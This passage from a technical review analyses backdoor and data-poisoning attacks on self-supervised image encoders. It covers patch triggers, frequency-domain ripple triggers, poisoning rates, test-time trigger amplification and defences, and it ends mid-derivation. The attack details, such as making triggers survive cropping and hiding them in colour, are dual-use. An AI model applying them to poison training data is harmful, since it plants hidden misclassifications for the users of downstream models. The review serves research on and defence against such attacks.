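Their explanation is that colour can't separate images of the same colour. They prove, again in the idealised model, that if an image, its partner and all the negatives share a feature, the best encoder ignores that feature. Training mostly on hard negatives nearly meets this condition for the features the encoder has already learned, and so pushes the encoder towards other features.

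The same reasoning applies to triggers, though Robinson and colleagues do not discuss this. Once an encoder detects a trigger, the hardest negatives for a poisoned image will probably be other poisoned images. The trigger can't distinguish these from one another, so a low temperature should weaken its influence. But if only a few images in a batch are poisoned, there are few such negatives, and the trigger still separates each poisoned image from the clean ones.

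Robinson and colleagues also proposed a remedy called implicit feature modification. It slightly lowers the positive pair's similarity score in the loss and slightly raises each negative pair's, which makes the task harder to solve with the features the encoder already uses. The encoder represented colour, shape and texture better at all three temperatures they tried, with no trade-off among the three features. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the best setting raised accuracy from 80.4% to 81.1%.

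Later work has kept the basic finding and mostly looked for better remedies. *Your contrastive learning problem is secretly a distribution alignment problem* (2025) builds on the same kind of proof and attributes suppression to the part of the loss that spreads features evenly over the sphere. In *Zero-Flow Encoders*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that random, superficial patterns such as a watermark easily mislead objectives based on the information shared by two views. *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), which studies audio encoders, treats suppression as established.

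Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression*, give a definition that is useful for judging evidence about triggers. They choose a property $h(X)$ of the altered image $X$ and ask how well a linear function of the features $f(X)$ can recover it:

$$
e(f) = \inf_{a}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(h(X) - a^{\top}\big(f(X) - \mathbb{E}f(X)\big)\right)^2\right]
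$$

Here $h$ has mean zero, and $a$ is the list of weights in the linear function. The encoder suppresses the property if this error is above zero. Few real encoders would give an error of exactly zero, so the size of the error matters more than whether it is zero. The features may still contain a suppressed property in a form that no linear function can extract. If $h$ records whether a trigger is present, a failed linear probe shows that the trigger isn't easy to read from the features, but a classifier with more layers might still detect it.

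### What a rare trigger is worth to the loss

The random bits appeared on every image, while a trigger appears on only a few. The following calculation is an idealised illustration of how much that matters, not a measurement. Suppose that an encoder has to pick an image's partner from $N$ candidates. If it uses everything the views share as well as possible, its loss is about

$$
\mathcal{L} \approx \ln N - I
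$$

where $I$ is the information the two views share through the features, measured in nats (one bit is 0.69 nats). This works only while $I$ is well below $\ln N$, because the loss can't fall below zero. With 512 candidates, $\ln N$ is 6.24. Two random bits supply 1.39 nats and leave plenty for the picture to contribute. Fifteen supply 10.4, more than the loss can reward.

Now take ten equally common classes and put a trigger on 10% of the cats, which is 1% of all images. Assume that the trigger survives in both views and the encoder detects it perfectly. Separating the classes is worth $\ln 10 = 2.30$ nats on every image. After that, detecting the trigger picks out one cat in ten, which adds another 2.30 nats on a triggered image. On a cat without the trigger, its absence adds $\ln(1/0.9)$, or about 0.105 nats. On the other nine classes it adds nothing. The average gain over the dataset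 is

$$
0.01 \times 2.30 + 0.09 \times 0.105 \approx 0.03 \text{ nats}
$$

Learning the classes lowers the loss about 70 times as much as learning the trigger. A trigger this rare therefore can't crowd out image content the way fifteen random bits do, and an encoder that learned it should still do well on clean images. An encoder that missed it would have almost the same loss, so minimizing the overall loss puts little pressure on an encoder to learn the trigger, and the loss is little help in telling whether it has.

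However, the gain on a single triggered image is as large as the gain from knowing its class. A batch of 512 would contain about five such images, each providing a strong training signal to detect the pattern. Whether that is enough depends on the network, the length of training and how easy the pattern is to detect, which the calculation does not include.

A higher poisoning rate should help at first. The average gain peaks at 0.07 nats when half the cat images carry the trigger. It falls to zero when they all do, because the trigger then adds no information beyond the class. Poisoning every cat image could still be dangerous, since an encoder that has not yet learned to recognise cats could use the trigger instead.

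The calculation also gives no advantage to a clean-label attack. Detecting the trigger is worth about 0.033 nats when all the triggered images belong to one class, but would be worth about 0.056 nats if the same number were spread evenly over all ten. The one-class value is lower because knowing the class already provides some of the same information. If encoders connect a trigger to a class more readily when only that class carries it, the reason must be how the network builds its features.

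Rare features are also at a disadvantage in Xue and colleagues' theory. In their linear model, when there is not enough room for every feature, the simplest of the lowest-loss encoders keeps those with the most variance over the whole dataset, and appearing on few images lowers a feature's variance. If a trigger on 1% of images behaved this way, it would have to be about ten times as strong as the class feature to have the same variance. A modern encoder may have room for both, though. Xue and colleagues also prove that suppression can occur however much room there is, if the alterations disturb the class feature but leave intact an irrelevant feature that differs on nearly every image. Fifteen random bits are such a feature, but a trigger that is the same on every poisoned image is not.

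This arithmetic doesn't cover BYOL or SimSiam, which have no negatives and so no list of $N$ candidates. Even without negative pairs, learning one feature can still suppress another. In Li, Fan and colleagues' test with digits on photographs, a linear classifier on BYOL features recognised only 15.5% of the digits, about the same as with SimCLR. Chen and colleagues also saw suppression in preliminary tests of BYOL with random bits.

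### How a trigger differs from bits and digits

The added signals also vary from image to image. A long random number almost identifies its image, so the encoder can meet its training objective without using the picture. It still needs the picture when the trigger is constant, so training can favor keeping both kinds of information.

The photographs with overlaid digits come closer to this situation when the training set contains only a few distinct digits, because many photographs then share the same one. In those runs, the encoder kept more of the ImageNet content but scored lower on digits. The test used all the MNIST digits, including many that were not in the training set, so the low score may mean that the encoder hadn't seen enough varieties of handwriting, not that it failed to detect the digits it had seen. Chen and colleagues did not run the direct test, which would be to put one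 digit on a small share of the photographs and check whether a probe can detect it.

The random bits were also protected from SimCLR's changes to the picture, whereas a trigger is exposed to them because an attacker has to put it in the picture itself.

Finally, the random numbers added to these datasets had no relation to what the images showed, so the experiments establish that an encoder can learn an added pattern, but not that it will associate the pattern with a class such as cats. Saha and colleagues, whose patch attack this work helped to motivate, created that association by putting the patch on images of a single class.

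## A patch placed at random on images of one class

In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the only trigger confined to one class appeared on distorted images. Saha and colleagues avoided this complication in *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, a 2021 paper extended in 2022, by putting a trigger patch on ordinary photographs. They trained the classifier only on clean, correctly labelled images, so any link between the trigger and the class must come from the encoder.

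They used ImageNet-100, a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes with about 1,300 training images each. For each attack they chose a target class, such as Rottweilers, and pasted a patch on half of its training images, which poisoned about 650 images, or 0.5% of the dataset. The patch was a random 4×4 grid of colours enlarged to 50×50 pixels, about 5% of the image, and its position varied from image to image. Tejankar, Sanjabi and colleagues (2023), in *Defending Against Patch-based Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, generated their poisoned images with the same code and report leaving a margin of 25% on every side. The patch therefore probably stayed near the middle, where a random crop is less likely to miss it.

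After pretraining, Saha and colleagues trained a linear probe on 1% of the training images, about 13 per class. They pasted the trigger on all 5,000 validation images, 4,950 of which were from classes other than the target.

Saha and colleagues tested six methods, three of which (MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF) pull together the features of two views. MoCo v2 is contrastive and takes its negatives from a long queue of recent images. MSF extends BYOL by also pulling a view towards images that already have similar features. The other three don't compare views. Jigsaw trains an encoder to work out the order of shuffled tiles, and RotNet trains one to tell how far an image has been rotated. A masked autoencoder (MAE) learns to fill in the hidden three quarters of an image. MAE did badly with a linear probe, so Saha and colleagues fine-tuned the whole network on the labelled images instead.

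| Method | False positives, clean encoder | False positives, poisoned encoder | Lowest and highest of ten attacks | Attack success rate | Rate with 10% of the labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 23 | 461 | 96 to 1,480 | 9.3% | 12.2% |
| BYOL | 15 | 1,442 | 289 to 3,682 | 29.1% | 37.8% |
| MSF | 13 | 830 | 14 to 2,520 | 16.8% | 30.1% |
| Jigsaw | 47 | 58 | 5 to 88 | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| RotNet | 49 | 63 | 13 to 154 | 1.3% | 0.6% |
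| MAE, fine-tuned | 13 | 82 | 13 to 291 | 1.7% | – |

The ten attacks on each method each used a different target class and trigger. The published averages for clean encoders match only the first five class-trigger pairs. The averages over all ten pairs are about 30, 32, 17, 61, 52 and 15. With these figures, Jigsaw no longer shows an increase, and the other results change little.

For the three methods that match views, the results contradict the claim that triggered images stay with their true class. Poisoning did not lower accuracy on clean images (49.9% with clean MoCo v2 encoders and 50.1% with poisoned ones), so a user who tested only clean images would not notice the backdoor.

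### An uneven effect

With gas masks as the target, the BYOL attack succeeded on 74% of triggered images. With vacuum cleaners, it produced 289 false positives, compared with 126 from a clean encoder. No class was easy to attack with every training method. Tabby cats gave the strongest result with MoCo v2 (1,480 false positives) and one of the weakest with MSF (35), while ambulances gave 103 with MoCo v2 and 2,520 with MSF. Each class had its own trigger, so these differences could come from the class or the pattern. Saha and colleagues also seem to have trained only one encoder per attack, so some of the spread may be due to chance.

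In a few cases the attack barely changed the number of false positives for the target class. MSF with Rottweilers gave 15 with a clean encoder and 14 with a poisoned one. Accuracy on triggered images still fell from 53.9% to 38.8% in the same test, or about 750 more errors. The encoder had evidently learned to respond to the patch, but the probe assigned the affected images to classes other than Rottweiler. When Saha and colleagues trained the probe on 10% of the labels, false positives rose to 382 for this pair and from 607 to 3,379 for MSF with geese.

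A low attack success rate with one probe is therefore weak evidence that an encoder ignored the trigger. The attack on MoCo v2 with pickup trucks is a more convincing failure, because false positives rose only from 12 to 96 and accuracy on triggered images barely changed. The probe trained with more labels still gave 158 false positives.

Training the probe on more clean labels strengthened the attack, on average, for all three methods that match views. With more examples, the probe presumably locates the target class more accurately in feature space, so if the triggered images lie near that class, the probe classifies more of them as the target.

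### Controlling where the trigger appears

Saha and colleagues attribute the backdoor to two properties of the patch. Its rigid appearance makes it an easy way to match two views, and it appears only on Rottweilers, so the encoder learns it as part of the context in which Rottweilers occur. At test time, the patch alone is then enough to give another image the features of a Rottweiler.

Another possible explanation is random cropping, which sometimes leaves the patch in only one of the two views of a poisoned photograph. Training pulls the two views together, which might tie the patch directly to the dog. To test this, Saha and colleagues trained MoCo v2 with the patch in only one view of each poisoned image. Average false positives fell from 461 to 52, compared with about 30 for clean encoders.

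The result is what one would expect from the loss. If only one view has the patch, an encoder that responds to the patch makes the two views less alike, so training discourages that response. If both views show the target object, a dog, the encoder could match them by the dog and ignore the patch, so the test is evidence against the second explanation only for such pairs.

A further test kept the one-view trigger on the target class and added the patch, in both views, to another 0.5% of images from random classes. These extra images were meant to teach the encoder to detect the patch without favouring any class. False positives stayed low, at 47. But accuracy on triggered images was 47.5%, slightly higher than with a clean encoder, so there is no sign that the encoder learned to detect the patch. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when an encoder has a trigger feature that isn't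 tied to a class.

An untargeted attack comes closer. Saha and colleagues put the patch on 5% of all training images, about 6,500, chosen without regard to class. With MoCo v2, accuracy on triggered images fell from 46.6% to 41.7%, averaged over five triggers:

| Trigger | Clean encoder | Poisoned encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.5% | 30.6% |
| 12 | 46.4% | 46.5% |
| 14 | 46.6% | 42.6% |
| 16 | 47.0% | 45.3% |
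| 18 | 46.6% | 43.4% |

Most of the average drop comes from trigger 10, and without it the average is about 2 points. So at least one pattern became a strong feature even though it marked no class, while another had no visible effect despite appearing on thousands of images. The patches were all the same size and came from the same procedure, so size and rigidity don't easily explain the difference.

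At the standard 0.5% poisoning rate, the targeted attack on MoCo v2 reduced accuracy on triggered images from 47.0% to 42.5%. The untargeted attack reduced it by about as much but used ten times as many poisoned images. Saha and colleagues say that accuracy fell much less in the untargeted attack than in the targeted one. That is true when the comparison is with their strongest targeted attack on MoCo v2, which used a 1% poisoning rate and left accuracy at 31.8%.

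This is some evidence that confining the patch to one class makes it more effective, though accuracy is an indirect measure. An encoder might detect a patch scattered across classes just as well without moving many images across a class boundary. A probe for the patch would have tested this more directly. Saha and colleagues also don't report which classes the misclassified images went to in the untargeted test. The experiments do support the view that an encoder can learn the patch even when it isn't tied to one class, and that when it is, the class determines where the encoder places images with the patch.

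Distillation, in which a new "student" encoder learns to copy the similarities that the poisoned encoder finds between clean images, removed most of the backdoor's effect. When the clean images amounted to a quarter of the training set, false positives fell from 1,683 to 38 and accuracy fell by 5.5 points. The student never saw a patch, so the trigger feature had nothing to respond to and apparently wasn't copied. If poisoning had mainly changed how the encoder represents Rottweilers, the student would probably have copied some of that change. The backdoor seems instead to be an extra response that stays inactive on clean images.

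Tejankar and colleagues tested another part of the hypothesis, that a small, distinctive region is an easy cue. They used i-CutMix, which pastes a piece of one training image onto another and adjusts the loss to match the mixture. In one attack with Rottweilers as the target, i-CutMix cut false positives from 1,412 to 268. Pasting pieces without adjusting the loss cut them to 104, while pasting a black box left them at 1,333 and pasting random noise left them at 1,480. Merely covering part of the image evidently does not help. They believe that pieces of other photographs force the encoder to rely on the whole image, since a striking detail no longer indicates what the rest of it shows.

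### How many poisoned images it takes

With MoCo v2, the attack was strongest at a poisoning rate of 1%, where every training image of the target class carried the patch. It succeeded on 34% of triggered images at that rate, compared with 9.3% at a rate of 0.5%. At 0.05%, or about 65 images, the result was almost the same as with a clean encoder.

The idealised calculation in the previous section implies that a patch on every Rottweiler does not help an encoder that already recognises the breed. The success at 1% therefore suggests that the encoder learns the patch before, or instead of, the features that distinguish Rottweilers. Every Rottweiler in the training data also has the patch, so nothing in training teaches the encoder to distinguish the patch from the breed.

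Tejankar and colleagues found a similar effect with a class from outside the main dataset. They added the patch to 700 pictures of one dish from Food101 and mixed them into ImageNet-100. They then pretrained a model on this data with BYOL and trained a probe on its features to classify the 101 dishes. The probe assigned 3,127 of the 5,000 triggered images of other food to the target dish, an attack success rate of 63%. A user who trains a classifier for a new task can therefore end up with a backdoor aimed at one of its classes, even if that class made up a tiny part of the pretraining data.

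Saha and colleagues also attacked MoCo v2 on the full ImageNet (1,000 classes and 1.3 million images). They poisoned every Rottweiler image, which was only 0.1% of the training data. False positives rose from 52 to 1,013, but the validation set has ten times as many images as in their 100-class experiments, so the attack success rate was about 2%.

That figure probably understates what the encoder learned. The five classes with the most false positives were all dog breeds: Doberman, Staffordshire bull terrier, schipperke, Entlebucher and Rottweiler. If the paper lists them in order, each of the other four received at least as many false positives as Rottweiler, and the five together accounted for at least 10% of the triggered images. An encoder trained without labels learns which pictures look alike, so the patch's effect need not be confined to one breed. The patch appears to have moved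 the images' features towards those of dogs that look like Rottweilers, and the probe then divided the images among the breeds.

Saha and colleagues used this in a second ImageNet attack, putting the patch on a tenth of the images in each of ten cat classes, from Persian cats to snow leopards, again for a poisoning rate of 0.1%. The three classes with the most false positives were Egyptian cat (1,538), tabby (608) and tiger cat (561), and five of the top ten were cats. A "class" in these experiments is therefore a group of similar-looking images, which may be broader than the label the attacker intended.

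At a rate of 0.1%, a batch of 256 images, the size Saha and colleagues used on ImageNet-100, would contain a poisoned image only about one time in four. Poisoned images evidently don't have to be in the same batch for an encoder to learn their trigger. Saha and colleagues suggest, but did not test, that a few hundred poisoned images might be enough at a much lower rate in a still larger dataset. Their ImageNet result covers only one class, one trigger and one method, so it is weak evidence about encoders trained on hundreds of millions of images.

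The t-SNE plots are consistent with the counts on ImageNet-100. Each shows 500 clean images from ten classes and 50 triggered ones. With a clean encoder, the triggered images are spread among the classes, and with a poisoned MoCo v2 encoder, they lie close to the target class. The caption says the target is tabby cat but the text says Rottweiler, which matters because the attack success rates for these two were 30% and 9%. In the plots for BYOL targeting gas masks and MSF targeting laptops, the triggered images form a cluster beside the target class. The BYOL plot shows the most successful attack in the paper, so it isn't typical.

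### Which pretraining methods learn the patch

Later groups have repeated the attack on ImageNet-100 with other methods and networks. Tejankar and colleagues used the same ten pairs of class and trigger. They added MoCo-v3, a contrastive method, with ViT-B, a vision transformer that cuts an image into tiles and processes them as a sequence. Chen, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Backdooring Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning by Noisy Alignment*, ran it as a baseline for their own attack. The table gives attack success rates at a poisoning rate of 0.5%:

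| Method | Saha and colleagues | Tejankar and colleagues | Chen and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 9.3% | 14.2% | 50.9% |
| BYOL | 29.1% | 42.0% | 70.2% |
| SimSiam | – | – | 51.2% |
| SimCLR | – | – | 33.9% |
| MoCo-v3, vision transformer | – | 34.5% | – |
| MAE, vision transformer, fine-tuned | 1.7% | 2.0% | – |
| Trained with labels | – | – | 24.8% |

The attack's success rates vary widely between groups, by a factor of five for MoCo v2. Chen and colleagues' classifier was also more accurate on clean images (68% with MoCo v2, against 50% in the original test), perhaps because it had more labelled data. More labelled data also raised the attack's success rate in the original experiments. Every method that matches views was still vulnerable, including the one with a vision transformer. At a 1% poisoning rate, the success rate for MoCo-v3 rose to 51.2%.

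The last row shows the result when Chen and colleagues trained a network with labels on the same poisoned images. The attack succeeded less often than with any of the four label-free methods, which is evidence against the idea that discarding labels blocks a backdoor. The network trained with labels could probably learn the class from the dog without relying much on the patch, as in Turner and colleagues' plain clean-label attacks.

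The order was reversed on CIFAR-10, where the attack success rate was 80.9% for training with labels and between 40.1% and 69.2% for the label-free methods. The patch was 8×8 pixels, about 6% of the image. Chen and colleagues poisoned 2,500 images, which is 5% of the dataset, although they give the rate as 0.5%. Discarding labels therefore made this clean-label attack less successful on CIFAR-10 and more successful on the other dataset, but did not prevent the backdoor on either.

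The attack was less successful in the most recent test, *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026). They poisoned 1% of CIFAR-10 with trucks as the target, and attack success ranged from about 13% with MoCo v2 to 39% with BYOL, against a chance level they put at 10%. On ImageNet-100 the attack almost completely failed. They attribute this to their patch's fixed size, which covered much less of a 224-pixel image than of a 32-pixel one. The patch in the earlier ImageNet-100 tests covered 5% of the picture, so the failure is evidence about small patches, not large images. Their encoders were also weaker, with 32% accuracy for clean MoCo v2.

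Dai and colleagues also measured whether the patch makes an encoder represent unrelated images more similarly, which is a more direct sign of a trigger feature. Adding the patch raised the average cosine similarity between images by 0.054 in the MoCo v2 encoder trained on poisoned CIFAR-10, and by 0.022 to 0.024 in encoders trained on three other datasets without the patch. The training images also differed, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that the poisoned encoder had learned to respond to the patch even though the attack barely succeeded.

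BYOL was more vulnerable than MoCo v2 in all three ImageNet-100 comparisons that gave a clear effect, possibly because it doesn't use negatives. At a poisoning rate of 0.5%, about 330 of the 65,536 images in MoCo v2's queue are poisoned. They would act as hard negatives for one another and so weaken the trigger's influence. On CIFAR-10, however, BYOL was the most vulnerable method in Dai and colleagues' test but the least vulnerable in Chen and colleagues'.

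Saha and colleagues predicted that Jigsaw and RotNet would resist the attack because neither method trains the encoder to represent two views of an image similarly. The attack had low success rates against both, as predicted, but these encoders were also poor. Their accuracy was about 20% with 1% of the labels, and an encoder that barely distinguishes Rottweilers from other classes can hardly link a patch to them. Tejankar and colleagues left both methods out of their later tests because of this low accuracy.

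RotNet's encoder also responded to the patch. With 10% of the labels, accuracy on triggered images was 34.6% for the clean encoder and 26.6% for the poisoned one, while accuracy on clean images was about 40% for both. This is probably because the coloured patch was always upright on the poisoned photographs, so its orientation showed how far each image had been rotated. That would make the patch useful for predicting rotation, which is RotNet's task, without linking it to dogs. False positives for the target class did not rise, which suggests that the training objective affects both whether the encoder learns a trigger and what it associates with that trigger.

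### Masked autoencoders

Fine-tuning may also explain the low rate for MAE, since Saha and colleagues fine-tuned that encoder and left the others frozen. Tejankar and colleagues provide a fairer comparison by fine-tuning a poisoned MoCo-v3 encoder on 1% of the labels. Its false positives fell from 1,709 to 686, so fine-tuning removes part of the backdoor. A poisoned MAE encoder with the same type of network, also fine-tuned on 1% of the labels, produced 98 false positives. The MAE figure covers four target classes and the MoCo-v3 figure apparently covers all ten, but that difference alone probably doesn't explain a sevenfold gap.

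In *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling*, Shen, He and colleagues (2022) pretrained masked autoencoders on 20 ImageNet classes, then trained classifiers for several datasets without fine-tuning the encoder. With a single patch at a random position, the attack succeeded on 28.9% of images from STL10, which has ten classes, compared with 15.1% for a clean encoder. On CIFAR-10 the success rates were 53.0% and 50.2%, so the patch pushed about half the images into the target class even when it was absent from the encoder's training data.

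With nine copies of the patch on each image, the attack's success rate rose sharply, to 97.7% on STL10 (against 17.5% for a clean encoder) and 61.0% on the 20 ImageNet classes (against 8.1%). The poisoning rate was about 4.5%, nearly the whole target class, so these figures aren't comparable with those at 0.5%. But they show that methods that don't match views can also link a trigger to a class.

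Shen and colleagues suggest that a single patch fails because the masking often hides it, but this explanation seems incomplete. If the patch was 50 pixels wide, as in some of their other tests, it overlapped at least 16 of the tiles into which MAE divides the image. MAE hides three quarters of all tiles at random, so it would hide all 16 less than 1% of the time. In their tests, a single patch also had even less effect on CAE, a related method that hides only half the image.

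Alternatively, copies may help because each can be predicted from the others. When some are hidden and others visible, an encoder that recognises the pattern can help to fill in the hidden ones. A single patch provides fewer such clues, although its visible parts could still help to reconstruct its hidden parts. On this account, repetition gives a masked autoencoder another place where the same pattern appears, as the second view does for a contrastive method. Repetition made much less difference to MoCo-v3, for which Tejankar and colleagues found that five copies on each poisoned image raised false positives from 1,709 to 1,997.

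The pattern also mattered. Nine plain white squares had no effect on MAE. Coloured patch 14 reached 62.7% on STL10 but 0% on CIFAR-10, where a clean encoder gave 57.6%. Poisoning had clearly changed how the encoder responded to that patch, but on CIFAR-10 the change moved images away from the target class. Even nine copies had a limited effect on CAE, which gave 15.7% on STL10, compared with 12.5% for a clean encoder.

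For a single patch, the difference between objectives has held in tests since 2021, and it isn't due only to fine-tuning or to the type of network. The main gap is that the comparisons by Tejankar, Chen and Dai and their colleagues don't include DINO, a family of methods that train one network to match another's output for a different view of the same image. Saha and colleagues' hypothesis implies that DINO should learn the patch, because it also pulls two views together. The closest case these studies have tested is MoCo-v3 on a vision transformer.

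## A frequency pattern spread over the whole image

A random crop can cut off a patch. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning*, Li, Pang and colleagues replaced the patch with a faint pattern that covers the whole image. Like the patch attack, their 2022 method, CTRL, is clean-label and changes only training images.

### A trigger made of waves

A digital picture is equivalent to a sum of regular waves, some as broad as the picture and some only a pixel or two wide. A frequency-domain trigger strengthens a few of these waves by a fixed amount. In the picture, the change looks like a faint ripple that repeats from edge to edge. Li and colleagues put the ripple only in the picture's colour, because people notice small changes in colour less easily than small changes in brightness.

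Cropping never removes the trigger, because the ripple repeats across the image and any crop of reasonable size contains many repeats. A crop that starts further to the right only shifts the wave, and a flip reverses it. The training program also enlarges each crop to full size, so the encoder has to recognise the ripple at different widths. The smallest crops in these experiments covered a fifth of the picture, and enlarging them made details about 2.2 times as wide.

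Other alterations can erase the pattern. The program turned each view grey with a probability of 20%, which removes nearly all of a pattern that exists only in colour. Both views of a poisoned image would keep their colour 64% of the time, and only one would 32% of the time. The training did not include blur, which mattered a great deal in later tests.

### Results at a poisoning rate of 1%

Li and colleagues trained ResNet-18 encoders with SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam. They then trained a small two-layer classifier on 50 clean, correctly labelled images per class. For comparison, they ran the patch attack of Saha and colleagues twice, with the patch at random positions and with the patch always in the lower right corner. The table gives attack success rates from 2022:

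| Dataset | Trigger | SimCLR | BYOL | SimSiam |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Frequency pattern | 85.3% | 61.9% | 74.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch, random position | 33.2% | 46.2% | 53.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Patch, fixed corner | 10.5% | 11.2% | 10.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Clean encoder | 9.9% | 12.2% | 11.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | Frequency pattern | 68.8% | 42.3% | 83.9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Patch, random position | 4.2% | 6.3% | 4.9% |
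| CIFAR-100 | Patch, fixed corner | 1.2% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | Frequency pattern | 20.4% | 37.9% | 39.2% |
| ImageNet-100 | Patch, random position | 10.2% | 7.6% | 5.5% |
| ImageNet-100 | Patch, fixed corner | 1.1% | 1.2% | 1.3% |

These rates cover the whole test set, including images that belong to the target class, so a classifier without a backdoor scores about 10% on CIFAR-10 and 1% on the two datasets with 100 classes. After correcting for this, the 33.2% for the patch means that the trigger moved roughly a quarter of the images from other classes into the target class.

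The frequency pattern is stronger evidence than the patch against the claim that triggered images stay with their true class. On CIFAR-100 with SimSiam, the classifier assigned 83.9% of triggered images to the target class, although it classified only 52.6% of clean images correctly.

The effect persisted when the classifier was trained on a different dataset from the encoder. When Li and colleagues pretrained a SimCLR encoder on poisoned CIFAR-100 and trained the classifier on CIFAR-10, accuracy was 55.7% on clean images and 20.5% on triggered ones. When the target class was missing from the second dataset, the classifier tended to assign triggered images to similar classes. With "truck" as the target, for example, it assigned them to "bus", "pickup truck" and "train". Saha and colleagues had seen the same pattern with dog breeds.

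### Why the corner patch failed

The patch in a fixed corner is the most useful comparison in the table, because it did no better than chance with any method on any dataset. Like the triggers in the successful patch attacks, it was rigid, easy to see and confined to one class, and it differed from them only in position.

A patch's position strongly affects how often a crop contains all of it. In a rough calculation for a 5×5 patch in a 32×32 picture, with square crops that cover between 20% and 100% of the picture, only about 8% of crops contain all of a patch in a corner, because a crop has to reach the edge in both directions. About 56% contain all of a patch at a random position. About half of the crops contain some part of the corner patch, but the encoder then sees a different fragment each time.

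Both views contain the whole corner patch in fewer than 1% of cases. Pairs in which only one view contains it are more than 20 times as common. Cropping alone therefore brings a fixed corner patch close to the one-view condition in which the effect of Saha and colleagues' attack almost disappeared.

This supports Huang and colleagues' explanation that cropping and recolouring damage the trigger too much. Most of their attacks also spread the trigger over many classes, so either cause could have protected the encoder. But the corner patch failed even though every poisoned image belonged to the target class, so confining a trigger to one class is not enough if the trigger rarely survives in both views.

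The published figures don't show whether the encoder ignored the corner patch completely. Li and colleagues don't report accuracy on images with the patch, and Saha and colleagues found cases where accuracy fell sharply without more images being classified as the target class. Still, all nine results were close to chance, so the patch probably had little effect.

### How strong was the earlier attack?

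Li and colleagues introduce CTRL as a large improvement on attacks that rarely worked, and say that the patch attack succeeds at most 2% of the time on ImageNet-100. But in the counts that Saha and colleagues published, only three of their 30 separate attacks on MoCo v2, BYOL and MSF had a success rate of 2% or less.

The figure does fit two other sets of results from Saha and colleagues. Their attack succeeded about 2% of the time on the full ImageNet, and its average success rates on ImageNet-100 were below 2% for the three methods that don't match views. Li and colleagues may have confused the datasets or relied on results from the first version of the paper, which is the version they cite. When they reran the patch attack on ImageNet-100, they got success rates between 5.5% and 10.2%.

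The rerun was probably weaker than it needed to be. Li and colleagues shrank the ImageNet-100 pictures to 64×64 pixels and give 5×5 as an example of their patch size. A patch that size covers 0.6% of the picture, compared with about 5% in the original experiment. The larger patch that Chen and colleagues used on CIFAR-10 in 2025 did better with SimCLR and SimSiam, although they also poisoned more images. The frequency pattern beat the patch in the 2022 comparison, but part of the gap is due to the patch's small size.

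### A stronger trigger at test time

The best-known figure for CTRL is a success rate of at least 99% on CIFAR-10, but the highest rate in the main results is 85.3%. The difference comes from how strong the attacker makes the ripple after training. To keep the poisoned images from being noticed, an attacker can use a faint ripple in the training data, then a stronger one on the images he wants misclassified.

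Li and colleagues tested this with SimCLR by varying the trigger's strength while keeping the encoder the same. The attack succeeded 36% of the time at the strength used in training and 99% of the time at five times that strength. The results in the main table fall between these because the test-time trigger there was twice as strong as the one in the training images.

An attacker is free to do all of this. The gradual rise suggests that the encoder's response to the ripple grows with the ripple's strength rather than switching on at a fixed level. A very strong pattern, though, might also disturb an encoder that had never seen it. The clean encoders in the table show that this isn't a problem at ordinary strength, but Li and colleagues do not give a clean-encoder figure for the strength that produced 99%.

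*FreqDoor* (2026) reports a similar effect in a model that handles both images and text. With the trained model kept fixed, raising the trigger's share of the selected frequencies from 5% to 15% increased success from 20.4% to 46.8%, but made the triggered images less similar to the originals. Such models can also learn from text during training, so the experiment is evidence about frequency triggers in general, not about learning from pixels alone.

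### How stable the rates are

The figures in the main table are less precise than they look. For SimCLR on CIFAR-10 at the lower trigger strength, the test above gave 36%, but Li and colleagues report 67.3% in a separate test of how users adapt the encoder. The two tests appear to use the same settings.

A test of which pictures to poison raises the same doubt. Li and colleagues tried three ways of choosing pictures from the target class. For SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the success rate was 85.3% with random pictures, 57.1% with pictures near the middle of the class in feature space, and 31.2% with pictures spread across the class. They concluded that random selection works best in this setting.

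On CIFAR-100, however, a class has only 500 training images, which is also 1% of the dataset, so all three rules should select the whole class and produce identical training data. But the rates for SimSiam were 83.9%, 78.6% and 53.9%. If the poisoned sets were identical, chance alone can move the result by 30 points. The number of poisoned images may not match the stated percentage exactly, since Li and colleagues also describe 100 images out of 50,000 as 0.5% when it is 0.2%.

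The type of network also mattered. With SimCLR on CIFAR-10, the rate was 85.3% for ResNet-18, 79.8% for MobileNet-V2, 54.8% for SqueezeNet and 38.3% for ShuffleNet-V2. The attack worked on all four, but the range is wide. Li and colleagues nonetheless take these results as a sign that the attack is insensitive to the network.

Variation of this size cannot explain the main finding, because the rates for the frequency pattern are far above those for clean encoders. But it does mean we can conclude little from the order of SimCLR, BYOL and SimSiam in the table.

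Poisoning only 0.1% of the images, or about 50, still had an effect. The attack success rate was 12% on CIFAR-100 and about 24% on CIFAR-10 with SimCLR. The second figure is calculated from the increase that Li and colleagues report. As with the patch, most batches that contained a poisoned image must have contained only one.

### Why matching views might tie the trigger to the class

An encoder could learn the ripple without connecting it to any class. To explain the connection, Li and colleagues assume that the features of a triggered picture are a weighted average of the features of the clean picture and those of the trigger alone. For a picture $x$ of the target class and a trigger $r$,

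$$
f(x \oplus r) = (1-\alpha)\,f(x) + \alpha\,f(r)
$$

where $f$ is the encoder, $\oplus$ adds the trigger, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's share of the features. Write $x^{+}$ and $r^{+}$ for the same picture and trigger as they appear in the second view. Multiplying out the dot product of the two views gives

$$
\begin{aligned}
f(x \oplus r)\cdot f(x^{+} \oplus r^{+}) ={}& (1-\alpha)^2\, f(x)\cdot f(x^{+}) \\
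&+ \alpha^2\, f(r)\cdot f(r^{+}) \\
&+ \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[f(x)\cdot f(r^{+}) + f(r)\cdot f(x^{+})\right]
\end{aligned}
$$

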